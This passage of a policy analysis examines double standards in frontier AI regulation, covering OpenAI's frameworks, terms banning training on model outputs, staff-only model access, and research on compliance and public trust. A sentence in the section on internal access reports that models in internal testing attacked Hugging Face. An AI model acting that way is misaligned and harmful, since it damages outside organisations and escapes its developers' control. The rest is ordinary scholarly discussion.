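| A model that can exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No set consequence, but OpenAI must keep the remaining risk "acceptable" |
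| Loss of control | No category of its own | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Models that only staff use | Covers significant agents | Covers them "in some cases" |

The legal document addresses smaller disasters and adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it leaves out OpenAI's clearest promise, to halt development at the Critical level. That omission would make it much harder for California to bring a case if OpenAI broke the promise. OpenAI (2026) says it has two documents because its own practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. This is plausible, and a company that wants to experiment with strict rules may need to do so without risking a lawsuit. But the public then has to keep track of which promises are in the legal document.

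California has tried this kind of law before. Since 2004 it has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it, with few requirements for how much the policy must protect users. Many companies responded with long policies that reserve broad rights to use people's data. Such policies are easy to follow and protect users very little.

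Minimum requirements set by outsiders can counter this tendency. OpenAI's legal framework covers loss of control largely because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess that risk. An auditor could also check whether a company had kept its promises, but according to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. Audits alone would not make a vague promise stricter. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the standards, rather than the companies being audited.

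A smaller reform would require companies to give notice before weakening their frameworks. If changes could not apply to models already in testing, a developer could still lower its standards, but not in order to release one of those models.

### Rules for customers and rules for themselves

Developers also write rules for other people, and critics accuse them of exempting themselves. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar terms. Yet all three trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking.

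The companies defend their own training as fair use, a limit on American copyright that allows some unlicensed copying. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, accepted that defence for Anthropic's training on books, calling the use highly transformative. He did not extend it to the pirated copies Anthropic kept in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case. Other courts have not yet resolved whether training on copyrighted work is fair use more generally.

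The ban on copying outputs has a different basis, because customers accept it when they open an account, whereas reading a book involves no contract. Developers also argue that copying a model through distillation removes safeguards that took years to build. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and warned that the copies could spread dangerous abilities without protections.

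Safety is a good reason for some ban on training on a model's outputs, but not for this one, which follows the developer's commercial interest more closely than the danger. The terms bar a small company with excellent safeguards from training a competing model on the outputs, but may let a reckless company train on them if its product does not compete.

The contract argument is stronger against book authors than against websites, because many websites also have terms of use. *The New York Times* changed its terms in August 2023 to forbid AI training. OpenAI began letting websites block its crawler that month and has since paid several publishers for access, so its current practice is closer to the rule it sets for customers. The double standard is harder to deny for material it collected earlier, because the developers want compensation or control when others learn from their work but offered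 neither to the people whose work they learned from.

Frontier developers also keep some abilities for their own staff. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that general users do not get Astra's strongest hacking functions, and that OpenAI acknowledged this would prevent some legitimate defensive work. Anthropic similarly limited its first Mythos model to selected organizations.

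The justification is sound for misuse. A company can screen its employees, log what they do and dismiss them, but it cannot do that to millions of strangers. It also has to run a model internally to learn whether the model is safe. None of this helps if the danger comes from the model itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, and no customer was involved. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers therefore recommend that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

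Staff access also gives the company a commercial advantage, because it can use its best model to write code and plan experiments for months before anyone else can buy it. A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons could show that those reasons are genuine by applying the same monitoring to its own staff's use and publishing how widely they use the model.

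## How perceived double standards affect compliance

Critics of double standards in AI regulation often warn that if a leading developer can reinterpret its own rules or escape a law, other companies will see less reason to obey. Whether that is true depends on why people and companies follow rules. Researchers have three main explanations, which lead to different predictions about what happens when a powerful company avoids the rules.

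### Three explanations of compliance

Tyler thinks people obey authorities whose procedures they consider fair. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book, notes that Tyler also gives weight to people's own moral standards. Tyler thinks people judge procedures largely by things other than the result, such as whether they had a chance to state their case. A government that people consider fair can therefore keep their support through hard times. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, argue that threats, by contrast, can weaken people's own commitment to the rules.

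The political scientist Margaret Levi put more weight on whether other people comply. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of taxation from ancient Rome to modern Australia, she called tax payment "quasi-voluntary" because taxpayers choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. She argued that they continue to pay as long as they believe that the government keeps its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers pay too. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, by Levi, Tyler and Sacks, also treats military enlistment as quasi-voluntary. Scholz, another political scientist, applied the idea to modern income tax in his book *Neither Fear nor Duty*.

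The third explanation is deterrence. In Becker's model, a company weighs its gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty. Whether other companies comply matters only if it affects the company's estimate of its own chances of being punished.

Suppose that Northgate, the invented company far ahead of its rivals, skips a safety test that its published framework requires. California's attorney general knows and does nothing, and a journalist reports the story. Or suppose instead that a law makes Northgate alone run the test. The theories predict different responses:

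| Explanation | Rivals, when Northgate escapes | Northgate, when the law singles it out |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness (Tyler) | They comply less if they think the attorney general acted unfairly, even if their own risk is unchanged | It complies less, unless officials heard its case and gave good reasons |
| Reciprocity (Levi) | They comply less if the test costs enough for Northgate's saving to hurt them | It complies less if its rivals gain by skipping the test |
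| Deterrence (Becker) | They comply less only if they now expect to escape too | It complies if the expected penalty exceeds the saving |

The clearest test case is a small rival that believes the attorney general spared Northgate because of its lawyers and political friends. The rival has neither, so its own chance of a fine is unchanged. Deterrence theory predicts that it will keep running its tests, while Tyler's theory predicts that it will become less careful. The most useful studies are therefore those in which people learn that someone else gets special treatment but learn nothing new about their own risk of punishment.

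### Experiments and surveys on individuals

For Tyler's Chicago panel study, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in spring 1984 and called back 804 of them a year later. They asked how often people broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler's summary of the study, reports that both legitimacy and personal morality influenced compliance.

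Tyler used the panel to check whether people who came to think worse of the police or courts later broke the law more often. But only 291 people in the second round had a personal stake in recent dealings with the police or courts. Hamilton admired the data but warned that other causal models might fit them just as well, and that the panel results most needed replication. People also reported their own behavior, and those who break laws may criticize the police to justify themselves.

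The American criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed later research in "Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance" (2017). They accepted that people who think the police act fairly tend to report obeying the law more, but concluded that researchers had not shown that fair treatment causes people to obey.

*Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (Gächter and Schulz, 2016) studied whether people who live among rule-breakers are less honest. In the experiment, 2,568 students in 23 countries each rolled a die twice in private and reported the first roll. A report of one to five paid that many units of money and a six paid nothing, so honest students would have averaged 2.5 units. The study compared the reports with an index of political fraud, tax evasion and corruption in each country, based on data at least eight years older than the experiment.

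Students in countries with less rule-breaking claimed 3.17 units on average, compared with 3.53 in countries with more, a fairly small gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The estimated share of students who claimed the maximum whatever they rolled was unrelated to the index, but countries with more rule-breaking had fewer fully honest students. The average claim in those countries was close to what one would expect if everybody reported the better of the two rolls, a form of cheating that people can engage in while still thinking of themselves as honest.

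The disputes over safety frameworks are similar, because developers have more often reinterpreted their rules than openly ignored them. But the dice experiment is weak evidence about double standards. Countries differ in many ways, and students from more individualist countries also claimed less. The index also measures how common rule-breaking is, not whether powerful people get away with it.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tests cause and effect more directly, in experiments with 14,034 people, most of them recruited online. Participants moved a circle to a traffic light and then to a finishing line, losing money every second. The rule was to wait for green, and between 55% and 70% did, although waiting cost them about half of their earnings and jumping the light hurt nobody.

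In one version of an experiment on waiting at a traffic light, participants repeated the task while watching circles that replayed other people's moves. Of those who repeated it without watching others, 77% waited, compared with 55% of those who saw all six others jump the light. A single rule-breaker reduced compliance by about eight percentage points, while groups in which everybody waited barely raised it. The share of rule-breakers in the group mattered more than their number. *People are conditional rule followers* (Desmet and Engel, 2021) also found that people follow a rule more when others do, but learning that few others complied did not reduce compliance in its experiment. The two findings conflict on whether seeing others break a rule reduces compliance, which is the effect that critics of double standards fear, and the conflict is unresolved.

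Gächter and colleagues also tested penalties in a version of the experiment where breaking the rule cancelled a small donation to charity. Without a penalty, 61% of participants waited. When breaking the rule carried a 10% chance of losing all their earnings, 62% waited, and at a 90% chance, 78% did. Becker's model explains why the 10% risk had little effect, since on average it costs less than the certain loss of half from waiting. But the model also wrongly implies that nobody would wait without a penalty.

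### Taxpayers who learn about the rich

The traffic-light experiments applied the same rule and the same odds to everyone, so they can show whether rule-breaking spreads but not how people respond to favoritism. Tax research comes closer to testing that response. *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* describes a field experiment on property tax appeals, which the wealthiest households use disproportionately. The participants were taxpayers in Dallas, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Tax Avoidance By the Wealthy Contagious?*

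The researchers told some participants how often the richest 1% of households appeal. These participants came to see the system as less fair, but official records showed no change in how often they appealed themselves. Learning how often similar households appealed had no effect either. Learning how much money an appeal could save them did change participants' choices.

This is close to the small rival's situation, and the result favors deterrence theory, since people responded to their own gains and not to their sense of unfairness. However, an appeal is legal and takes some effort, so someone who thinks the rich get special treatment might not appeal but might still hide some income.

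Other tax studies did find changes in behavior, and in those the public learned something about the authorities. Jönköping University's *Cautionary tales* (2019) summarizes a study in which news about celebrities' tax troubles made ordinary taxpayers more compliant, especially when the celebrities had to stand trial. *Revealed Corruption, Taxation, and Fiscal Accountability* (Timmons and Garfias, 2015) used Brazil's random audits of town governments and found that, in the short run, property tax revenue rose after clean reports and fell as the audits revealed more corruption. Residents may have paid less because they thought the government had broken its side of Levi's bargain, although a tax office in the middle of a scandal may also collect less.

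Laboratory work suggests that the way people describe a rule affects how fast violations spread. In *Bringing tax avoiders to light*, some groups began with few people paying in full, and compliance then collapsed quickly. This was common when the instructions presented tax neutrally, and rare when they presented avoidance as a moral failing and the group could find out who had avoided paying.

There is less evidence about people who feel singled out. In "The Role of Trust in Nurturing Compliance" (2004), Kristina Murphy surveyed 2,292 Australians whom the tax office had accused of avoidance. She concluded that threats sometimes fail to make people comply and that people defer more willingly to an authority they think is acting fairly. This supports Tyler, but people who have just received a large tax bill have a reason to call the tax office unfair.

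Rich taxpayers are a better comparison for AI companies than ordinary taxpayers are. A review by Gangl and colleagues (2020) reports that the wealthy comply less on average, partly because they have skilled advisers. A Minnesota experiment shows how such advice may change the effect of a threat. In 1995 the state's tax department warned a random group of taxpayers that it would examine their next returns closely. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) report that people with low and middle incomes then declared more than a control group did, while people with high incomes declared less. The high-income group was small, so the result may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that the rich and their accountants treated an audit as a negotiation and opened with a low offer.

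### How firms respond to penalties against others

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked whether companies learn from each other's punishments. They picked eight penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, including multimillion-dollar fines and prison sentences. They then telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at each of 233 sites in the same industries and states.

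Only 42% of respondents recognized the case from their own industry, although 89% remembered some fine against another company. About 63% said their firm had at some time acted on such news, most often by reviewing its existing program. Larger firms were more likely to have acted. But people who thought a violator would probably be caught and fined were no more likely to report action than people who doubted it, which is hard to explain if fear of penalties drives compliance.

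Thornton and colleagues concluded that most firms already intend to comply, out of duty or concern for their reputation. News of a penalty reminds these firms to check their own systems and reassures them that they are not foolish to spend money on compliance while competitors cheat. Thornton and colleagues cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the Second World War. He thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the 5% were caught.

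Bowles's view is close to Levi's theory, and it predicts serious compliance problems if a leading company visibly escapes punishment. The survey supports this view only indirectly, mostly through managers' disapproving comments about violators and the 85% who thought the penalty in their industry's case was reasonable. About 70% of the sites had fewer than 100 employees, and the survey took place after a quarter-century of serious environmental enforcement. Thornton and colleagues warn that penalties may matter more in a program's early years.

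Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied the monthly water pollution reports that 217 large American pulp and paper mills had to file from 1988 to 1996. Regulators imposed 24 fines in that period, averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds, and other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. The effect on other mills shrank to roughly a quarter in the second year. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

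The sample includes only two dozen fines, imposed by eight of the 23 authorities. An agency that starts fining mills may be getting tougher in other ways too, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of the fines. The mills also reported their own pollution, so some of the improvement could be misreporting. Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector present and found no sign of misreporting.

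Managers in the survey barely followed penalties elsewhere, while the mills in the other study reacted strongly to them. Size probably explains much of the difference. The mills were major dischargers that dealt with the same agency every month, so a fine gave them direct information about a regulator they knew. The survey mostly reached small firms and asked about a press release.

Norms also have limits where compliance is expensive. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) examined trucking, where many small firms compete on price and cleaner trucks are expensive. Social pressure had much less effect there than in industries with large, visible factories.

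### What AI companies have said and done

Nobody has run comparable studies of AI developers, so the evidence consists of a few companies' statements and actions. In the best-known refusals, Meta objected to legal uncertainty and overreach in the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI said that the parts it left unsigned would harm innovation. Neither company objected to unequal treatment, such as a lighter burden on its rivals.

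Companies tie their restraint to their rivals' conduct. Several safety frameworks include conditions about competitors' releases that closely match Levi's theory, and Kaplan gave competitors' progress as a reason for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause. These statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company that wanted to relax a promise for commercial reasons would say the same thing.

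Some actions are evidence against the reassurance idea. Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model in April 2026, and OpenAI interrupted training in August, without waiting for rivals to do the same. But both companies were near the front of the field, where a short delay does less harm than it would to a company struggling to catch up. OpenAI's request that California extend SB 53 fits the idea better, because the extension would make its rivals pay for monitoring too.

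OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic. This resembles how the mills responded when a neighbor was fined, although OpenAI may also have shared the officials' worries about hacking.

Anthropic, the only developer that officials have clearly singled out, obeyed the export controls and sued over the Pentagon's measures. It also kept refusing the contract clause, which it was legally free to do, despite the threat of an enormous penalty. Tyler predicts that unfair treatment reduces compliance, but a company with good lawyers can take its grievance to court, so the effect may appear as litigation or less voluntary cooperation well before it appears as lawbreaking.

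Regulators depend on voluntary cooperation because they learn about most incidents from developers. The EU's AI Office has sent its toughest questions to two companies that disclosed their incidents. If other developers conclude that disclosure attracts investigators while silence does not, deterrence theory predicts fewer reports. Tax evidence supports this worry. Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported in 2011 that Danish taxpayers evaded almost nothing on income that employers or banks also reported to the government, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayers themselves reported.

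### Applying the findings to a handful of companies

The studies mostly concern individuals or large numbers of firms. Perhaps six developers meet the strictest frontier thresholds, and they watch one another closely.

| Finding | How well it applies to frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Many firms never hear of penalties against others | Badly, since every developer would know of a fine within hours |
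| A fine on one firm improves the others | Fairly well, if the fine exceeds the gain from the violation |
| Warnings without fines change nothing | Partly, because a formal EU request can lead to a fine of 3% of turnover |
| Learning about the rich changes opinions but not choices | Fairly well, since companies calculate their gains more carefully than households do |
| People copy rule-breakers they can see | Unclear, since boards and lawyers make the big decisions |
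| Rich taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation | Well, since developers have expert staff and the regulators depend on their information |

Tyler's findings may apply better to the people inside a company than to the company itself. Thornton and colleagues observe that compliance officials are often professionals with a strong sense of duty. Engineers who run safety tests are in a similar position. If they come to believe the state excuses a rival, they may lose arguments with colleagues who want to ship sooner, even though the company's chance of being fined has not changed.

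Contagion, where it does occur, is also more dangerous in a small group. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) how a group's behavior can depend on one member. Suppose six developers all run a costly test. Company A would run it alone, B runs it only if at least one other company does, C needs two others, D three, E four and F all five. If officials excuse A and it stops, F sees only four others running the test and stops too. E then sees three and stops, and so on until nobody runs the test. If B to F had each needed only two others, A's exit would have changed nothing.

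Nobody knows how much noncompliance by rivals would lead a developer to stop complying, but it must depend on how burdensome compliance is. No developer is likely to stop filing a one-page incident report because a rival failed to file one. A promise to delay a model for months is much more likely to be abandoned, because a rival that breaks such a promise can take customers from those who keep it.

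Penalties that are too small could make matters worse. If California imposed its maximum fine for the early release in the earlier example, the largest developer's rivals would learn that it still made a profit of about $18 million from the violation. Fines averaging $48,000 worked on paper mills, but a mill can often avoid a violation through better maintenance, and it gains little by polluting slightly more. A frontier developer has far more to gain from an early release, so a fine reassures its rivals only if it takes that gain away.

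## How perceived double standards affect public trust

Most people will never have to comply with a frontier AI law, so a double standard in one could change whom they trust but not whether they comply. The best evidence that people react badly when the powerful escape a rule comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence on AI is mostly opinion polls, which show plenty of distrust but seldom what causes it.

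### Trust in companies, regulators and the technology

People can like a chatbot but distrust the company that sells it, or trust the company but doubt that officials could control it. Suppose California's attorney general excused Northgate, a hypothetical market leader, for skipping a safety test. People who heard about it would have reason to trust the attorney general and Northgate less, but not a rival's chatbot. A poll that measured only whether people "trust AI" would miss most of this loss of trust.

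*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, a 2025 study, measures trust in government, AI companies and the technology separately, while ordinary polls usually cover one or two of these. The Pew Research Center conducted the broadest recent American survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). YouGov (2026) surveyed Americans in the same month. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey with Bentley University, and *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey about safety rules. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, polled 1,928 adults in late 2025 (Parker, *Great (public) expectations*, 2025).

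| Object of trust | Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology | YouGov | How much people trust AI | 58% not much or not at all |
| The technology | Vigers and Lall | Trust in AI to make fair and unbiased decisions | 31% trust it at least somewhat, 60% distrust it |
| Businesses in general | Gallup | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| AI companies | Gottfried and colleagues | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% little or none |
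| Large technology companies | Parker | Trust in them to act in the public interest | 51% do not trust them |
| Regulators | Gottfried and colleagues | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% little or none |

Pew asked the same people both questions, and the government did worse than the companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found the same order when it asked whom Americans trust to use AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who trust a group minus the share who distrust it, was −14 for AI companies, −18 for large technology companies, and lower still for the federal government. Many Americans therefore already doubt the officials who would have to enforce frontier AI rules evenly.

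### Dominic Cummings's journey

In March 2020, early in Britain's first lockdown, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, travelled 420 kilometres to a family estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. Two newspapers reported the journey on 22 May. Other senior figures who broke lockdown rules had apologized and resigned, but Cummings did neither, and the government defended him.

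University College London was already surveying people about life in the pandemic, so researchers could compare confidence in government before and after the Cummings story. *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) analyzed 220,755 responses from 40,597 people between 24 April and 11 June. Participants rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). People in England rated the UK government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their own governments.

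In England, confidence in the government began to fall on 22 May and fell most steeply around 25 May, when Cummings defended himself on television. Confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments did not fall similarly. People also did not lose confidence in the health service or in their access to food and medicine, so general gloom about the pandemic is an unlikely explanation. By 17 June, 26 days after the story broke, confidence in England had not recovered and the gap with Scotland and Wales was growing. The published letter reports a clear fall but gives its size only in an appendix.

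The comparison isn't perfect, because England had announced on 10 May that it would start lifting its lockdown, while Scotland and Wales kept theirs. That announcement also lowered confidence in England, but confidence had steadied and risen slightly in the fortnight before the Cummings story. The timing therefore suggests that the story lowered confidence, though the different policies may have widened the gap with Scotland and Wales afterwards. The policy differences are a bigger problem for the study's other finding, that people in England followed the guidelines less and less compared with the Scots and the Welsh, because people in a country that is reopening have an obvious reason to relax.

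The decline had other causes besides Cummings. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that trust in the government as a source of information about the virus was falling well before the story broke. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) thought the affair may have been a "last straw" rather than a decisive moment.

The study also can't separate the effect of Cummings's journey from the effect of the government's decision to keep him. If the decision caused most of the loss of trust, the closest AI equivalent would be a regulator that excuses a leading developer. If the journey itself caused most of it, a developer that breaks its own rules could damage trust even when officials respond properly.

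### Whether confidence recovered

In later surveys, trust partly recovered and then fell again. Boehm, Boadu and colleagues (2023), in *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*, followed 873 smartphone users in England through eight surveys between October 2020 and December 2021. The share who trusted the government "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to control the virus was 28% around New Year 2021, rose to 44% in March after a successful start to vaccination, and fell to about 32% by December. It never returned to the highs of the first wave.

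Those highs are an inflated baseline, however, because people often rally behind a government at the start of a crisis. Thornborough, of the British Academy, writes that trust soon fell back to its low pre-pandemic level and stayed there. Trust probably failed to recover partly because it had returned to normal. Even so, a government that did something well gained 16 points in under three months, so people's opinions could still change after the scandal.

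Weinberg (2022), in *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, surveyed the same people in April 2020 and December 2021. Average trust in politicians fell by 13%, and by 19% among those who had the prime minister in mind. It fell most among people who were least satisfied with the government's performance on things like testing and the timing of decisions. That suggests competence mattered at least as much as fairness, but the second survey coincided with newspaper reports of lockdown parties in Downing Street, and people angry about the parties may have rated the government lower on everything else.

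The damage can spread to other institutions, though apparently not to all. The University of Essex's *How declining trust in the prime minister affects trust in British democracy* (2022) describes research which found that people who lose trust in the prime minister also lose trust in other political institutions. But Weinberg found little change among people thinking of their local member of Parliament, and the Cummings story did not affect confidence in the health service. By analogy, a scandal over favoritism toward an AI company might reduce trust in politicians and regulators in general more than trust in the people who test models.

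### What the public thinks of the rules for AI companies

Many people already believe that governments favor large technology firms. In an Ada Lovelace Institute poll described by Parker, 84% of respondents worried that official AI rules would serve the technology industry before the public. People often say they share a worry when a poll question names it, so fewer might have raised this one themselves.

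An American poll of 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 found less lopsided opinions. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reports that 61% thought Big Tech had too much influence on policy, and 49% thought President Trump was pursuing a pro-Big Tech agenda on AI. Only 13% thought families or workers benefited most. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry's power, commissioned the poll with Morning Consult.

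Pollsters seldom ask directly whether people expect AI companies to obey the rules. The nearest evidence is about who should write the rules and test AI systems. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall report, 97% wanted rules for AI safety and security, but only 16% would let each company create its own. People could choose more than one answer, and 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together. For testing before release, 72% wanted independent experts and 37% wanted the companies themselves. California lets each large developer write its own safety framework and requires no independent audit, so its law differs from what most of these respondents wanted.

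In public discussion groups described in Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted*, one participant thought fines might be insignificant to large technology companies. One remark doesn't show how common this view is, but California's $1 million maximum penalty gives it some support.

The best evidence on rules for the largest developers comes from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In the survey, 78% preferred requiring companies to put safety measures on their "most advanced models", while 8% preferred leaving all responsibility with users. Respondents also preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

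Favorable wording cannot entirely explain majorities this large, and Gallup also found that 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed. But the AI Policy Institute did not offer voters a law that treated all developers alike, so supporters of strict rules for everyone and supporters of strict rules for only the leading labs would both have picked the requirement. The poll therefore shows strong support for regulating frontier models but does not show what people think of sparing smaller companies.

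### The missing experiment

No published survey experiment appears to vary which AI developers a rule covers, or how evenly officials enforce it. The closest one is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

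People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They preferred governments to firms as rule-makers by only about three points. That preference was absent in India and South Africa and slightly reversed in Brazil. When the rules concerned the workplace, respondents across the seven countries showed no clear preference overall. The preference for governments was weaker than the AI Policy Institute's 62% to 24%, perhaps because people in the experiment had to weigh who wrote the rules against other features. The difference is a reason for caution about polls that ask about one feature alone.

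Researchers could test how double standards affect trust by showing people a news report about a developer that skipped a required safety test, and varying at random whether the developer was large or small and whether the regulator fined it. They would then ask separately about trust in the developer, the regulator and the technology. If failing to fine the developer reduced trust in the regulator more when the developer was large, that would be direct evidence of the harm critics fear. Another version could vary whether a law bound every developer or only the biggest, and whether the law included a reason for its scope.

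### Do people mind heavier duties for the powerful?

People probably like rules that are harder on powerful companies, and if so, unequal rules do not always erode trust. Gallup (2026) found in June that 67% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in small business, against 20% for large technology companies and 17% for big business. Exempting small AI firms is unlikely to offend many Americans, at least until they learn that a small firm's model may be as dangerous as a large one's.

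The Cummings case fits this view, since people were angry that a powerful man had escaped a rule that bound everyone else. It is not evidence that the public would have objected if he had faced a stricter rule. For frontier developers, the comparable cases are leniency and special advantages, such as a shield from lawsuits or a ban on state rules. Polls suggest that the public dislikes a ban on state rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16% of respondents would stop states from regulating AI. In the December poll, 24% favored barring state AI laws so that companies would not face a patchwork of rules, and 57% wanted states to be able to make their own.

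### Jobs, politics and other grievances

Distrust of AI has many possible causes besides double standards. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier, while the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Trust fell most among adults under 30, who had also grown much more worried about jobs. Pew found that 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Familiarity also matters. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* describes a poll of 3,727 British adults in which 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk, compared with 26% of weekly users.

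Politics explains much of the distrust of regulators. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. The two parties should not have moved so far in opposite directions if people judged regulators mainly by how evenly they treat companies. Democrats may think Trump favors technology companies, and their distrust of the companies also rose, by six points. But Republicans' distrust of the companies fell by seven points, so partisanship seems to shape whether people see favoritism.

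The Ada Lovelace Institute blames weak rules more than unequal ones for public distrust. Its policy lead, Nuala Polo, argues in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* that people who doubt that policy will protect them are more likely to lose confidence in the government. The institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of the British public said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. If this is right, a regulator that treated all developers alike but had weak rules would still be unpopular. Lundgren and Tallberg's results complicate the argument, because people who saw AI as risky were more likely than others to support regulating it, but people who distrusted technology firms or the government were not.

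Most of these surveys also came too early to measure reactions to the main episodes of 2026. Pew finished interviewing in February, days before the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, and the AI Policy Institute finished its poll on 11 June, the day before the export controls. Both polls preceded the attack on Hugging Face and the secret federal framework. A fellow at the AI Now Institute criticized the framework for leaving the public unable to judge the tests. If Pew repeats its questions, a fall in confidence among both Democrats and Republicans would be better evidence that these events mattered than another swing between the parties.
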